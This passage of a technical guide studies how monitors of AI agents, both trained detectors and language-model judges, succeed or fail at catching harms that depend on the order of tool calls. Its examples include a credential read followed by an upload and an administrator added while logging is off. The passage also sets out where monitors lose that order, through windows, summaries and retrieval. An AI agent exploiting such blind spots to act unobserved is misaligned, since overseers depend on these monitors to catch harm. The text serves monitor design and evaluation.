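|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | tool names, argument codes, output lengths and links | 0.640 |
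| GraphSAGE | text embeddings and links | 0.917 |
| Neural network without links | pooled text embeddings | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | pooled text embeddings | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | pooled text embeddings | 0.975 |

GraphSAGE is a graph network that updates the numbers for each call using those of its neighbours. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The pooled embeddings consist of the average and the maximum over all the calls in a session, so reordering the calls does not change them. The best detector in the table therefore used no information about the order of the calls.

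GraphSAGE, which uses the links, had an AUROC only 0.021 higher than the neural network without them, and scores varied by a similar amount between training runs. GAT, another graph network, scored 0.891, slightly below the network without links. GraphSAGE's small gain also isn't clear evidence that order helps detection, because the links have no direction.

RAS-Eval is also a poor test of order because its attacks mainly alter what passes between the agent and its tools. About 7% change only the arguments, 11% change only the outputs and 82% change both. For example, an attack may replace a file path or return "false" where a safety check should return "true". An attack can leave the order of tool calls unchanged, so even a perfect record of that order wouldn't reveal it.

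Detection rates were higher for attacks that changed more of the text. In one training run, GraphSAGE detected 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and outputs, but only 37% of those that changed just the arguments. The test included only 57 attacks of the second kind, so the 37% figure is uncertain.

Other differences between the classes may have helped the detectors. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions come from eight, so a detector might recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak found that tool names, argument codes and output lengths could not identify the model, but could not rule out clues in the text.

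The split between training and test data affected the results more than the links did. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both sets, the AUROC of another graph network without text rose from 0.640 to 0.898. The detector could score well by learning which tools belonged to which task. A sequence detector could similarly learn each task's usual order, so a random split could make order appear more useful than it is.

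On ATBench, whose short sessions offer few orderings to learn, a random forest on pooled text scored 0.784 and GraphSAGE 0.762.

### Separating order from everything else

A shuffled-order control would measure how much order contributes to a detector's score. The builder trains the same model twice, once on the original sessions and once on the same sessions with their steps in random order. The builder also shuffles the test sessions for the second version and keeps everything else the same, including the steps' contents and the number of training runs.

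If the GRU's AUROC stayed at 0.936 after shuffling, the order of the tools would have contributed nothing measurable. Order could account for the GRU's whole lead over logistic regression if shuffling lowered its AUROC to logistic regression's 0.879. Neither Abbasi and colleagues' paper nor Zavrak's includes this control. Shuffling cannot change the input to the models on pooled embeddings, so their results would stay the same.

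The builder should select the last 16 calls before shuffling, because the GRU reads only those calls and shuffling a longer session would change which ones it receives. If the aim is to test only the sequence input, the feature that counts immediate repeats should keep its original value in both versions. The builder also has to remove step numbers and timestamps, because the model could use them to recover the order.

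A model may be able to learn order even if shuffling the actions has little effect on its score. Suppose 1% of the attacks in a dataset depend on order and the rest contain obvious phrases. Even perfect detection of that 1% would barely change the average score. Testing on pairs with the same actions in different orders would measure the effect of order directly.

The builder of a detector can teach it order by including reordered pairs in the training data. For every session where the agent reads a credential and then uploads the log, the builder adds a harmless session with the same steps but the upload before the read. The two sessions have the same tool counts and the same text in each step, so the model can tell them apart only by order.

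The pairs should also vary in where the two steps occur, which unrelated calls come between them and what kind of credential is read. If the credential read is always step 4 in the harmful sessions, a model could learn that position instead of the relation between the read and the upload. Varying the pairs makes this shortcut less useful. Swapping independent steps in both members of a pair, while keeping their labels, also teaches the model which changes in order don't affect the label.

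## Asking a language model to judge the whole record

A language model can judge a trajectory without training on labelled sessions. The builder describes the harm, gives the model the record as text and asks for a verdict. Researchers usually call such a model a judge. To catch an order-dependent harm, the judge has to receive the order of the steps, and its verdict has to depend on that order. The builder can read the judge's input to check that it includes the order, but has to run an experiment to find out whether the verdict depends on it.

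### How a language model receives the order

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare tokens (words or parts of words) rather than whole steps. A typical model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. When it processes "add administrator", it can therefore take "disable logging" into account only if that command comes earlier.

Many models also use rotary position codes. Before comparing two tokens, the model rotates the list of numbers that represents each one by angles proportional to its position. The strength of the match is then

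score = qᵀ R(n − m) k,

where q and k are the lists for the tokens at positions m and n, and R(n − m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance and direction between them. The same two tokens can match strongly in one order and weakly in the other.

These positions are places in the judge's input, not times in the session, so if the software lists the steps in the wrong order, the judge receives them that way.

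### Where the order gets lost

The software that prepares the judge's input often shortens the record, which can remove the order of the actions before the model reads it. Suppose the change in the toggle test described earlier is adding a new administrator. Logging is on at the start, and it is off during the change only in the harmful order. The table shows what an online judge receives when the agent proposes the last command.

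| Preparation of the record | Input in the harmful order | Input in the harmless order |
|---|---|---|
| none | enable, disable, add administrator | disable, enable, add administrator |
| each call alone | add administrator | add administrator |
| last 16 steps, after a long gap | 16 unrelated steps, add administrator | 16 unrelated steps, add administrator |
| short summary | "changed the logging setting twice", add administrator | "changed the logging setting twice", add administrator |
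| search for related steps | disable, enable, add administrator | disable, enable, add administrator |

Except in the first row, the judge receives the same input in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

Cutting old steps does less damage than the table suggests. The cut removes the oldest steps first, so the latest logging command, which determines whether logging is on, is the last logging command to be removed. The judge loses this information only when every logging command has been cut. If it then assumes that logging is on, it misses the harmful order but doesn't raise a false alarm.

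A summary of an agent's actions preserves their order only if the writer states it. *MCP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives its judge a summarised execution trace. A monitor's builder could instruct the summariser to list every change to a safeguard with its step number. A safer method is to summarise each tool's output separately and leave the calls in their original order.

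A search for related steps usually ranks them by how similar their text is to the proposed action, not by when they happened. The builder can sort the results by step number before the judge reads them. But if the search returns the command that disabled logging and misses a later one that enabled it again, the judge will wrongly conclude that logging is off.

### What to show the judge

| Judge's input | Order that survives | Cost |
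|---|---|---|
| proposed action alone | none | lowest |
| recent steps | order within the window | level once the window is full |
| summary | whatever order the summary states | a model call to write it, then a short input |
| full record | all of it | grows with every step |
| list of state changes | order of the listed changes | short input, but the builder must choose what to list |

Giving an online judge the full record is expensive because the judge rereads the history at every call. In a session of N calls, it reads N(N − 1)/2 earlier steps in total, which is 1,176 for 49 calls and 14,365 for 170. Some providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

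A list of state changes is much shorter. In the logging example, it could be one line, "logging has been off since step 2", which the two-state machine described earlier can produce. The judge then doesn't have to work out the order itself. But the list will omit any change that the builder didn't think to track.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge's input affects its accuracy. Agents were given security-testing tasks in which the most direct route broke a limit set by the user, such as an instruction to leave a server alone. Five professional penetration testers, who attack computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses, labelled 4,897 proposed calls from 100 trajectories. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were violations.

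Eight language models then judged each call with five different inputs, all including the same general policy. The table gives the F1 scores of five of the models. Each column adds information to the one before it. The full record replaces the summaries with the original outputs and adds the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Call alone | Adding the user's request | Adding earlier calls | Adding summarised outputs | Full record |
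|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.000 | 0.533 | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.031 | 0.547 | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.595 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.011 | 0.553 | 0.494 | 0.480 | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.351 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.364 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.080 | 0.433 | 0.363 | 0.416 | 0.369 |

The user's request made the largest difference, because it contains the limits that the agent must respect. Adding the earlier calls raised the scores of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lowered those of the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 80.8% of violations without the earlier calls and only 42.8% with them, although its precision rose from 42.0% to 58.3%. Perhaps a long run of acceptable calls made the next one look routine, but the study did not test this.

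Judging 1,000 calls with GLM-5.2 cost $1.38 when the prompt included the request, $3.22 when it also included the earlier calls, and $6.01 when it included the full record. Caldwell and colleagues recommend using the request and earlier calls when cost matters. That option caught 87.2% of violations with a precision of 50.1%, but its precision would be about 20% if only 2% of calls were violations.

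Each combination of judge and input had only one run, so small differences, such as 0.637 against 0.639, mean little. For comparison, the human experts averaged an F1 of 0.78 when scored against the majority judgment of their colleagues.

The comparison shows the value of history but does not isolate the value of order, because the earlier calls reveal which actions occurred as well as their sequence, and no version of the input shuffled them. Some of the violations also do not depend on order. In one, the user allows an agent to read help-desk tickets but not to change who owns them, and the agent proposes to reassign a ticket to itself, which breaks the user's limit regardless of what the agent did before. Caldwell and colleagues also did not test a window of recent steps or a list of state changes.

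### AlignmentCheck

Abbasi and colleagues compared their trained detectors with one language-model monitor, AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions that Meta published for a language model acting as a judge. The judge receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on each step of finished sessions, showing it the tool names and arguments but not the outputs. AlignmentCheck's own rule counts a session as an attack if the judge flags any step.

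The table gives the results on AgentDojo.

| Model used as the judge | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, an open model | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

With the open model, more than nine in ten alerts would be false despite the high AUROC. The decision rule contributes because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, it would flag about 18% of harmless 20-step sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰).

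Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on AgentDojo, but its precision there is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions, which implies a precision of 0.054. Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the AgentDojo results may be too favorable.

These results don't show whether the judge used the order of the actions, because it always received the earlier actions in their original sequence. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names on AgentDrift, the open model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. This shows that the judge relied on what the tools do, but it could have done so without using the order in which they were called.

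AlignmentCheck's question is also poorly suited to some order-dependent harms. Suppose a user asks an agent to add an administrator and to move the log to a new disk, which requires turning logging off for a while. Every action serves the user's request in either order, so a judge that answers the question correctly will clear both orders. To catch the harmful one, the builder has to ask the judge whether the agent made any important change while logging was off.

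### What a judge misses when it reads only the outcome

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how a judge's input and the question it is given affect its judgments, using a simulated support desk where an agent must confirm that an order is eligible for a refund before issuing one. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by adding one fault to a correct run. In 200 of them, the reply to the customer stayed the same. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check but still send the usual reply.

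A medium-sized open model, Qwen2.5 14B, first judged the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's reply. In the four categories where the faulty run and its matching correct run had the same reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the category. It flagged the correct runs just as often because it received identical text, so these flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults.

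When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs in the test. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same input and instructions but flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

Mohammadi also showed Qwen every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Qwen still flagged every refund that the agent paid without the check or in the wrong amount, but it flagged only six of 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool and 32 of 50 in which the agent invented an argument. A judge that has the evidence it needs can therefore still miss a fault because of its instructions.

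None of the six kinds of fault changes the order of the steps. The closest one deletes the eligibility check, which a bag-of-actions monitor could detect. Moving the check to after the refund would test order better, but it would probably also change the check's output, because the simulator treats a purchase as ineligible once the agent has refunded it. The judge could then detect the fault from the output alone.

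### Experiments that shuffle the input

A more direct way to test whether a judge uses the order of steps is to shuffle them and compare its verdicts. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, did something similar with other parts of the input. They gave seven judges 98 proposed tool calls from customer-service conversations. Each judge received the company's policy, the conversation and the proposed call as labelled parts of one data file, and had to allow the call, block it or ask the user. The researchers then reordered the parts without changing their contents.

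Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable judge, but its decision still changed with the order for seven of the 98 calls. The other six judges' decisions changed for 17% to 91% of the calls. Repeating the same input rarely changed a decision, so random variation explains little of this. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allowing the call and blocking it.

The order of these parts carries no information, so a reliable judge would ignore it. The experiment shows that judges react to order that doesn't matter, but not whether they react to order that does. A judge could change its verdict when the policy is moved and also miss that logging was off. If swapping two steps changes a verdict, this sensitivity to irrelevant order may be the reason.

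Bounite and Iklassov reduced the problem by asking each judge three times with the parts in different orders and accepting a decision only if the answers agreed. The share of proposed calls that received contradictory decisions fell from 3–47%, depending on the judge, to 0–2%. The method triples the number of queries to the judge, and the judges reached no decision on 5–65% of the proposed calls. A builder who uses it should shuffle only the parts and keep the agent's steps in sequence.

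Two other works include reordering but don't measure its effect on a judge. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) covers attackers who delete, insert, modify or reorder the steps of task plans that agents share. Its defence detected 80% of attacks overall. But the defence combines a language model with a fixed check that the plan's order matches past trajectories, and that check could catch a reordered plan on its own.

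*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a trajectory to test a judge, such as removing a step or changing an argument. None of them reorders the steps, and KC reports no results for any of the nine. KC's tests on ordinary text do include shuffled sentences, but the published scores combine shuffling with four other kinds of damage.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 shuffles an agent's steps before a language model judges them, so how much the model's verdict depends on their order has not been measured.

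## Testing whether a monitor responds to order

A monitor responds to order correctly if its verdict changes when swapping two steps creates or removes a harm, and stays the same when the swap doesn't affect harm. A builder can test for both behaviors using only the monitor's verdicts, so the tests work on any monitor, including a language model behind a web service.

### Why an ordinary benchmark score is not enough

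A monitor can have a high AUROC on an ordinary benchmark even if it cannot detect order at all. Suppose 5% of the attacks depend on order. If a monitor ranks every other attack above every harmless session, but ranks these 5% no better than chance, its AUROC is still 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

In some datasets, the order of the important steps never varies. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes 2,520 runs for studying attacks on an agent's long-term memory. One input to its detector records whether the agent recalled a fact from memory before sending an email. In every session with both actions, the first recall comes before the first email, so this input is true exactly when both actions occur. A bag-of-actions monitor could compute it. A good score on these runs therefore can't show that a detector would notice the reverse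 order.

### Building reordered pairs

The builder writes a fixed series of calls that contains a harmful ordering. In a sandbox, the builder then applies the swap test described earlier to the two critical steps and saves the records of both runs.

Swapping two lines in a saved record would be quicker, but the outputs might no longer match the actions. Suppose the logging session ends with a call that prints the latest log entries. In the harmful order, the new administrator is missing from the printout. If the builder made the harmless record just by moving lines, the administrator would still be missing, even though logging was on during the change. A monitor could react to this contradiction instead of the order.

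Running the actions in both orders gives consistent outputs, but a monitor might then recognise the harm from a call's output alone. The builder should leave out calls whose output reveals the harm. In the deploy example, the support site should reply "received" in both runs, without giving the file's size.

The two records should also have the same user request, tools, arguments, wording and number of steps. The builder should delete remarks by the agent that reveal the order, such as "now that I have the token", and give both records the same series of timestamps. To check the match, the builder can confirm that a classifier that ignores order scores about 0.5 on the pairs.

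The critical steps should not always come last. If every harmful record ended with an upload and every harmless one with a credential read, a monitor could pass by checking only the final step. The test builder can prevent this by ending both kinds of record with the same few ordinary calls.

A program should check the state of the system to confirm the harm. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses this method to test whether agents complete their tasks. For a flight booking, the program checks that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so no language model has to judge the result. For the deploy example, the builder can put a unique fake token in .env and search for it in the file that the support site received. The search should find the token after the harmful order but not after the harmless one. If both runs leak the token, or neither does, the builder discards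 the pair. For an action that needs approval, the program has to compare the times of the approval and the action instead of the final states.

If the builder trains a detector on some of the pairs, both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a detector that memorised the contents of a harmful session would recognise them in the harmless twin and flag it, which could push the detector's score below chance. Pairs built from the same template should stay together for the same reason. *TRACTA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about time, acknowledges that its positive and negative examples may also share a timestamp schedule across the split. Giving each pair a new schedule avoids this.

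### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose a monitor judges 100 reordered pairs and gives these verdicts.

| | Harmless member flagged | Harmless member not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful member flagged | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Harmful member not flagged | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

An online monitor flags a session if it flags any of the session's steps. During the test, the software should record the flag but still run the call, because blocking it would change the rest of the session.

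The monitor's recall is 70% and its false-positive rate is 45%. To find out whether its verdict depends on order, the builder looks at the 35 pairs in which it flagged only one member. If the monitor couldn't tell which order was harmful, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5:

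p = 2 × [C(35, 0) + C(35, 1) + … + C(35, 5)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.00002,

where C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 35. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and if the pairs match in everything else, the verdict depends on order.

The effect size is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is (30 − 5)/100, or 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 36 points. The monitor can use order, but it judged both members correctly in only 30 of the 100 pairs.

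In the 40 pairs where the monitor flagged both members, it may have reacted to the presence of the two actions. In the 25 where it flagged neither, it may not have detected that one of the calls read a secret. If the monitor also produces scores, the builder should compare them within these 65 pairs. If the harmful member usually scores higher than its twin, a different threshold may separate more pairs.

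The sign test assumes that the pairs are independent. If all 100 pairs came from ten templates, two or three easy templates could supply most of the 30 successes. Many sessions in AgentDojo share a task, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single sessions. The builder can resample whole templates in the same way.

A language model's verdict on identical input can vary at random. Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 AlignmentCheck calls with each of their two models and got the same conclusion 97% of the time. A session contains many calls, so its overall verdict could vary more often. The builder can run the monitor on each record several times and use the majority verdict.

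### Swapping steps whose order does not matter

For the opposite test, the builder takes the same 200 records, swaps independent actions, such as the folder listing and the read of deploy.sh, and leaves the critical steps in place. The monitor's verdicts should not change. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes similar tests for agents, in which reordering the retrieved documents or the list of available tools should not affect the result.

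The builder should count changed verdicts, because many can change with little effect on the overall rate. Bounite and Iklassov showed this with Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. In the benchmark's code, Python's hash seed, an arbitrary number, determines whether the attacker's tool comes first or last in the agent's tool list. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. The overall success rate moved by at most five points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

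*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports the same effect in a model that chooses between competing lines of reasoning. Shuffling the lines of reasoning raised the model's accuracy on one dataset only slightly, from 34.83% to 35.17%, but changed some of its individual decisions.

Some verdicts would change even without a swap. The builder can measure this by running the monitor twice on each unchanged record, as de Zarzà and colleagues did with science problems. If swaps change 14 of 200 verdicts and repetition alone changes four, the swaps probably account for about ten of the 14.

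The shares of changed verdicts also show how robust the 25-point difference is. Bounite and Iklassov prove that the difference between two rates can move by no more than the sum of the two shares, because one changed verdict among 100 moves a rate by one point. If independent swaps change 8% of the verdicts on harmful records and 10% on harmless ones, the difference moves by at most 18 points and stays positive. If they change 15% and 12%, the difference could disappear if every change reduces it.

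In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on evaluators that judge whether a chatbot has given someone workable harmful instructions. They built the tests from OrdSense, their set of 137 wikiHow procedures. Each procedure appears in its original order, in another valid order, and in an order that puts a step before something it depends on, and the steps are worded the same way in all three.

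The last two columns of the table cover only the procedures that the evaluator accepted in their original order.

| Evaluator | Accepted in original order | Verdict changed by valid reordering | Verdict changed by invalid reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64 | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Language model with web search | 60 | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 136 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 76 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
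| SEAV | 136 | 9.6% | 61.0% |

StrongREJECT would pass a test that measured only stability, because order has almost no effect on its output. The plain language model detects most invalid orders, but its verdict also changes on a quarter of the valid ones. SEAV, which Wu and colleagues designed, identifies which steps depend on which and then checks the order separately.

They conclude that only SEAV combines stability with sensitivity to order. The language model with web search has a larger gap between the two rates than SEAV, but it accepted only 60 of the 137 procedures in their original order. A language model inferred the dependencies, so some of the "invalid" orders may work.

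The comparable figure for the monitor in the 100-pair example is 43%, because the monitor flagged 70 harmful records and cleared the harmless twins of 30 of them. This figure excludes the five pairs in which the monitor flagged only the harmless twin, so the builder should also report the sign test.

### What each pattern of results suggests

A monitor should pass both tests, and the way it fails helps the builder to find the fault.

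| Verdicts on reordered pairs | Verdicts after independent swaps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| mostly flags only the harmful member | rarely change | the monitor uses the relevant order |
| the same for both members | rarely change | the monitor ignores order or never receives it |
| mostly flags only the harmful member | often change | the monitor uses the relevant order but also reacts to accidental order |
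| flags either member equally often | often change | the monitor reacts to position or varies at random |
| mostly flags only the harmless member | rarely change | someone reversed a rule or a label, or the log lists steps in the wrong order |

When both members of a pair get the same verdict, the builder should compare the exact inputs the monitor received. If the inputs are identical, the software that prepared them removed the order, for example by summarising the steps. If they differ, the monitor received the order but didn't use it. Training on more pairs might then help if the monitor is a detector, and a clearer question might help if it is a language model.

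If swapping independent steps often changes the verdict, the builder can put the records in a standard form or, for a detector, add training examples with independent steps swapped, as described earlier.

The pairs should cover every kind of ordering the monitor is supposed to catch. For example, an online monitor with set memory can pass every credential pair and still fail when an agent disables logging and enables it again.

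### Retraining on shuffled steps

The shuffled-order control described earlier retrains a detector on shuffled sessions. Unlike the reordered pairs, it shows whether order contributes to the detector's score on ordinary data.

Shuffling can accidentally change more than the order. In one of *TRACTA*'s tests, the software shuffled each whole run before cutting it into windows, so each window could contain different events, possibly including some from later in the run. *TRACTA* therefore warns against attributing the large drop in performance to order alone. Cutting the windows first and then shuffling the steps inside each one keeps the same events in each window.

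The shuffling control is also uninformative if the score can't depend on order. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures how unstable a language model's reasoning becomes at each step. Its main score is the highest of these values, which stays the same when they are shuffled. The paper therefore uses shuffling mainly to test scores that depend on when the instability occurs.

The control is more useful with a third version of the training data, in which only independent actions swap places. If the detector does as well on this version as on the original but worse on fully shuffled sessions, it uses order that affects the result. If its score falls on the third version, it was relying on agents' habits, such as usually listing a folder first.

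The builder should train each version several times, because random starting values affect the score. For the GRU in Abbasi and colleagues' study, averages over three training runs differed from averages over ten by up to 0.015 AUROC. A drop of 0.01 after shuffling would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor responds to order.

### Increasing the gap between the critical steps

A monitor may detect a harmful order when the critical steps are next to each other but miss it when they are far apart. To test this, the builder puts 0, 4, 16 or 64 unrelated calls between these steps, using the same calls in both members of the pair. The program that checks the system's state should confirm that the harm is the same at every gap.

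A finite-state machine should give the same verdicts however many calls separate the two critical steps. If one call follows the second step, the GRU's 16-call window includes the first only when at most 13 calls separate them.

Beyond that point, the GRU may still appear to pass. In the harmful order, its 16 calls include the upload, and in the harmless order they include the credential read instead. A GRU that flags every upload would therefore flag only the harmful member of the pair, without connecting the two steps. The builder can detect this by adding sessions of the same length that contain an upload but no credential read. If the GRU flags these as often as the harmful members, it is reacting to the upload alone.

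Longer sessions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so the builder should report recall and the false-positive rate at each gap. If both rise by the same amount, the monitor has become no better at telling the two orders apart.

### From test results to alerts

The results on pairs can be turned into an expected number of alerts with the precision formula from the first section. If 2% of sessions are attacks, and the monitor has the recall of 70% and false-positive rate of 45% from the example, then

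precision = (0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.45) = 0.014 / 0.455 ≈ 3%.

In 1,000 sessions, the monitor would raise 455 alerts, and 14 of them, about 3%, would be real. An analyst who picked sessions at random would find attacks in 2% of them. The monitor therefore barely helps, even though the sign test leaves almost no doubt that it responds to order.

For half the alerts to be real, false alarms must be no more common than detected attacks. The highest acceptable false-positive rate is then

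0.02 × 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 1.4%.

This calculation is too pessimistic for most deployments because it treats every harmless session like a harmless twin. Each twin contains both critical actions and differs from an attack only in their order, whereas many ordinary sessions contain neither action. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar difference. Their detector that combines tool counts with behavioural features flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives.

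Suppose the monitor in the example flags 1% of ordinary harmless sessions. The next table shows how its precision depends on the mix of harmless sessions, with attacks still at 2%.

| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| all like the twins | 45% | 455 | 3% |
| 5% like the twins, 95% ordinary | 3.2% | 45 | 31% |
| all ordinary | 1% | 24 | 59% |

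The builder should report both false-positive rates. The rate on twins shows whether the monitor can separate the two orders, and the rate on ordinary sessions is needed to estimate an analyst's workload. To combine the rates, the builder must also estimate from real logs what share of harmless sessions contain both critical actions. For a coding agent that regularly reads credentials and calls outside servers, that share could be far more than 5%.

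Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many ordinary sessions. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 100 sessions, its true rate could still be about 3%. The builder would need about 210 sessions without a false alarm to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.4%.

The 70% recall also applies only to attacks like those in the pairs. Attacks that contain other evidence, such as a suspicious web address, may be easier to catch.

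### What existing test sets offer

Several published sets contain pairs of similar trajectories, but their creators changed something other than the order alone.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories for testing monitors. A language model plans a scenario with a chosen risk, and other components then generate the user's request, the tool calls, the outputs and the agent's replies. The system can turn the same scenario into an unsafe version, in which the agent fails, and a safe version, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly.

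Some scenarios have a setup phase, which is the same in the safe and unsafe versions, and a later phase in which the danger appears. At the dangerous step, the unsafe agent acts on the earlier information, while the safe agent refuses, checks the information or otherwise removes the danger. Because the agents take different actions, a bag-of-actions monitor could often detect the refusal or the extra check.

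ATBench has one label for departures from a required procedure, which covers omitted, reordered and badly performed steps, as well as failures to act. The labels for kinds of failure are also uncertain. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, they agreed with the benchmark's label 67.3% of the time. An auditor looking for reordered steps would therefore have to read the trajectories.

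ATBench's delayed risks can partly substitute for a gap test. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 84.6% of all unsafe trajectories and 96.0% of a subset with long contexts and delayed risks. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 20.7% and 6.0%. But the subset contains different scenarios, so these results don't show what would happen if the same two steps were further apart.

An auditor can search ATBench, or an organisation's own logs, for reordered pairs, meaning a safe and an unsafe trajectory that happen to contain the same calls in a different order. A program can find candidates by sorting each trajectory's calls alphabetically, including their arguments, and comparing the sorted lists. The auditor then has to check that the starting states and user requests also match. ATBench's tool outputs are simulated, so making new pairs from its scenarios would require building a working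 sandbox for those scenarios.

Other sets vary the situation, the decision or the timing:

- *AURA-Eval* (2026) keeps every step of the agent and edits the scenario until the correct label changes. This tests whether a monitor considers the context, but the order stays the same.
- *SafeBranch* (2026) starts two versions from the same state and history and changes the next action. In one example, an agent either wipes a running electric fan with a wet paper towel or switches the fan off first. Each version stops after that action, so the two don't contain the same steps. A builder could turn them into a reordered pair by having the agent do both actions in each version.
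- *StepShield* (2026) controls the point at which an agent starts to misbehave and measures how soon a monitor reacts. A monitor could react quickly to a suspicious action without considering what came before it.

Recorded rule violations are another source of material. LEANGUARD stopped 411 calls for a missing earlier step or a wrong order, and Sankar and colleagues attribute 164 of them solely to the two stricter rules in their set. A builder could search the 411 calls for sessions in which the agent later carried out the missing step, such as identifying the customer. Running the same calls in a sandbox with that step first would produce the harmless twin, provided the original order caused real harm rather than just breaking a rule.
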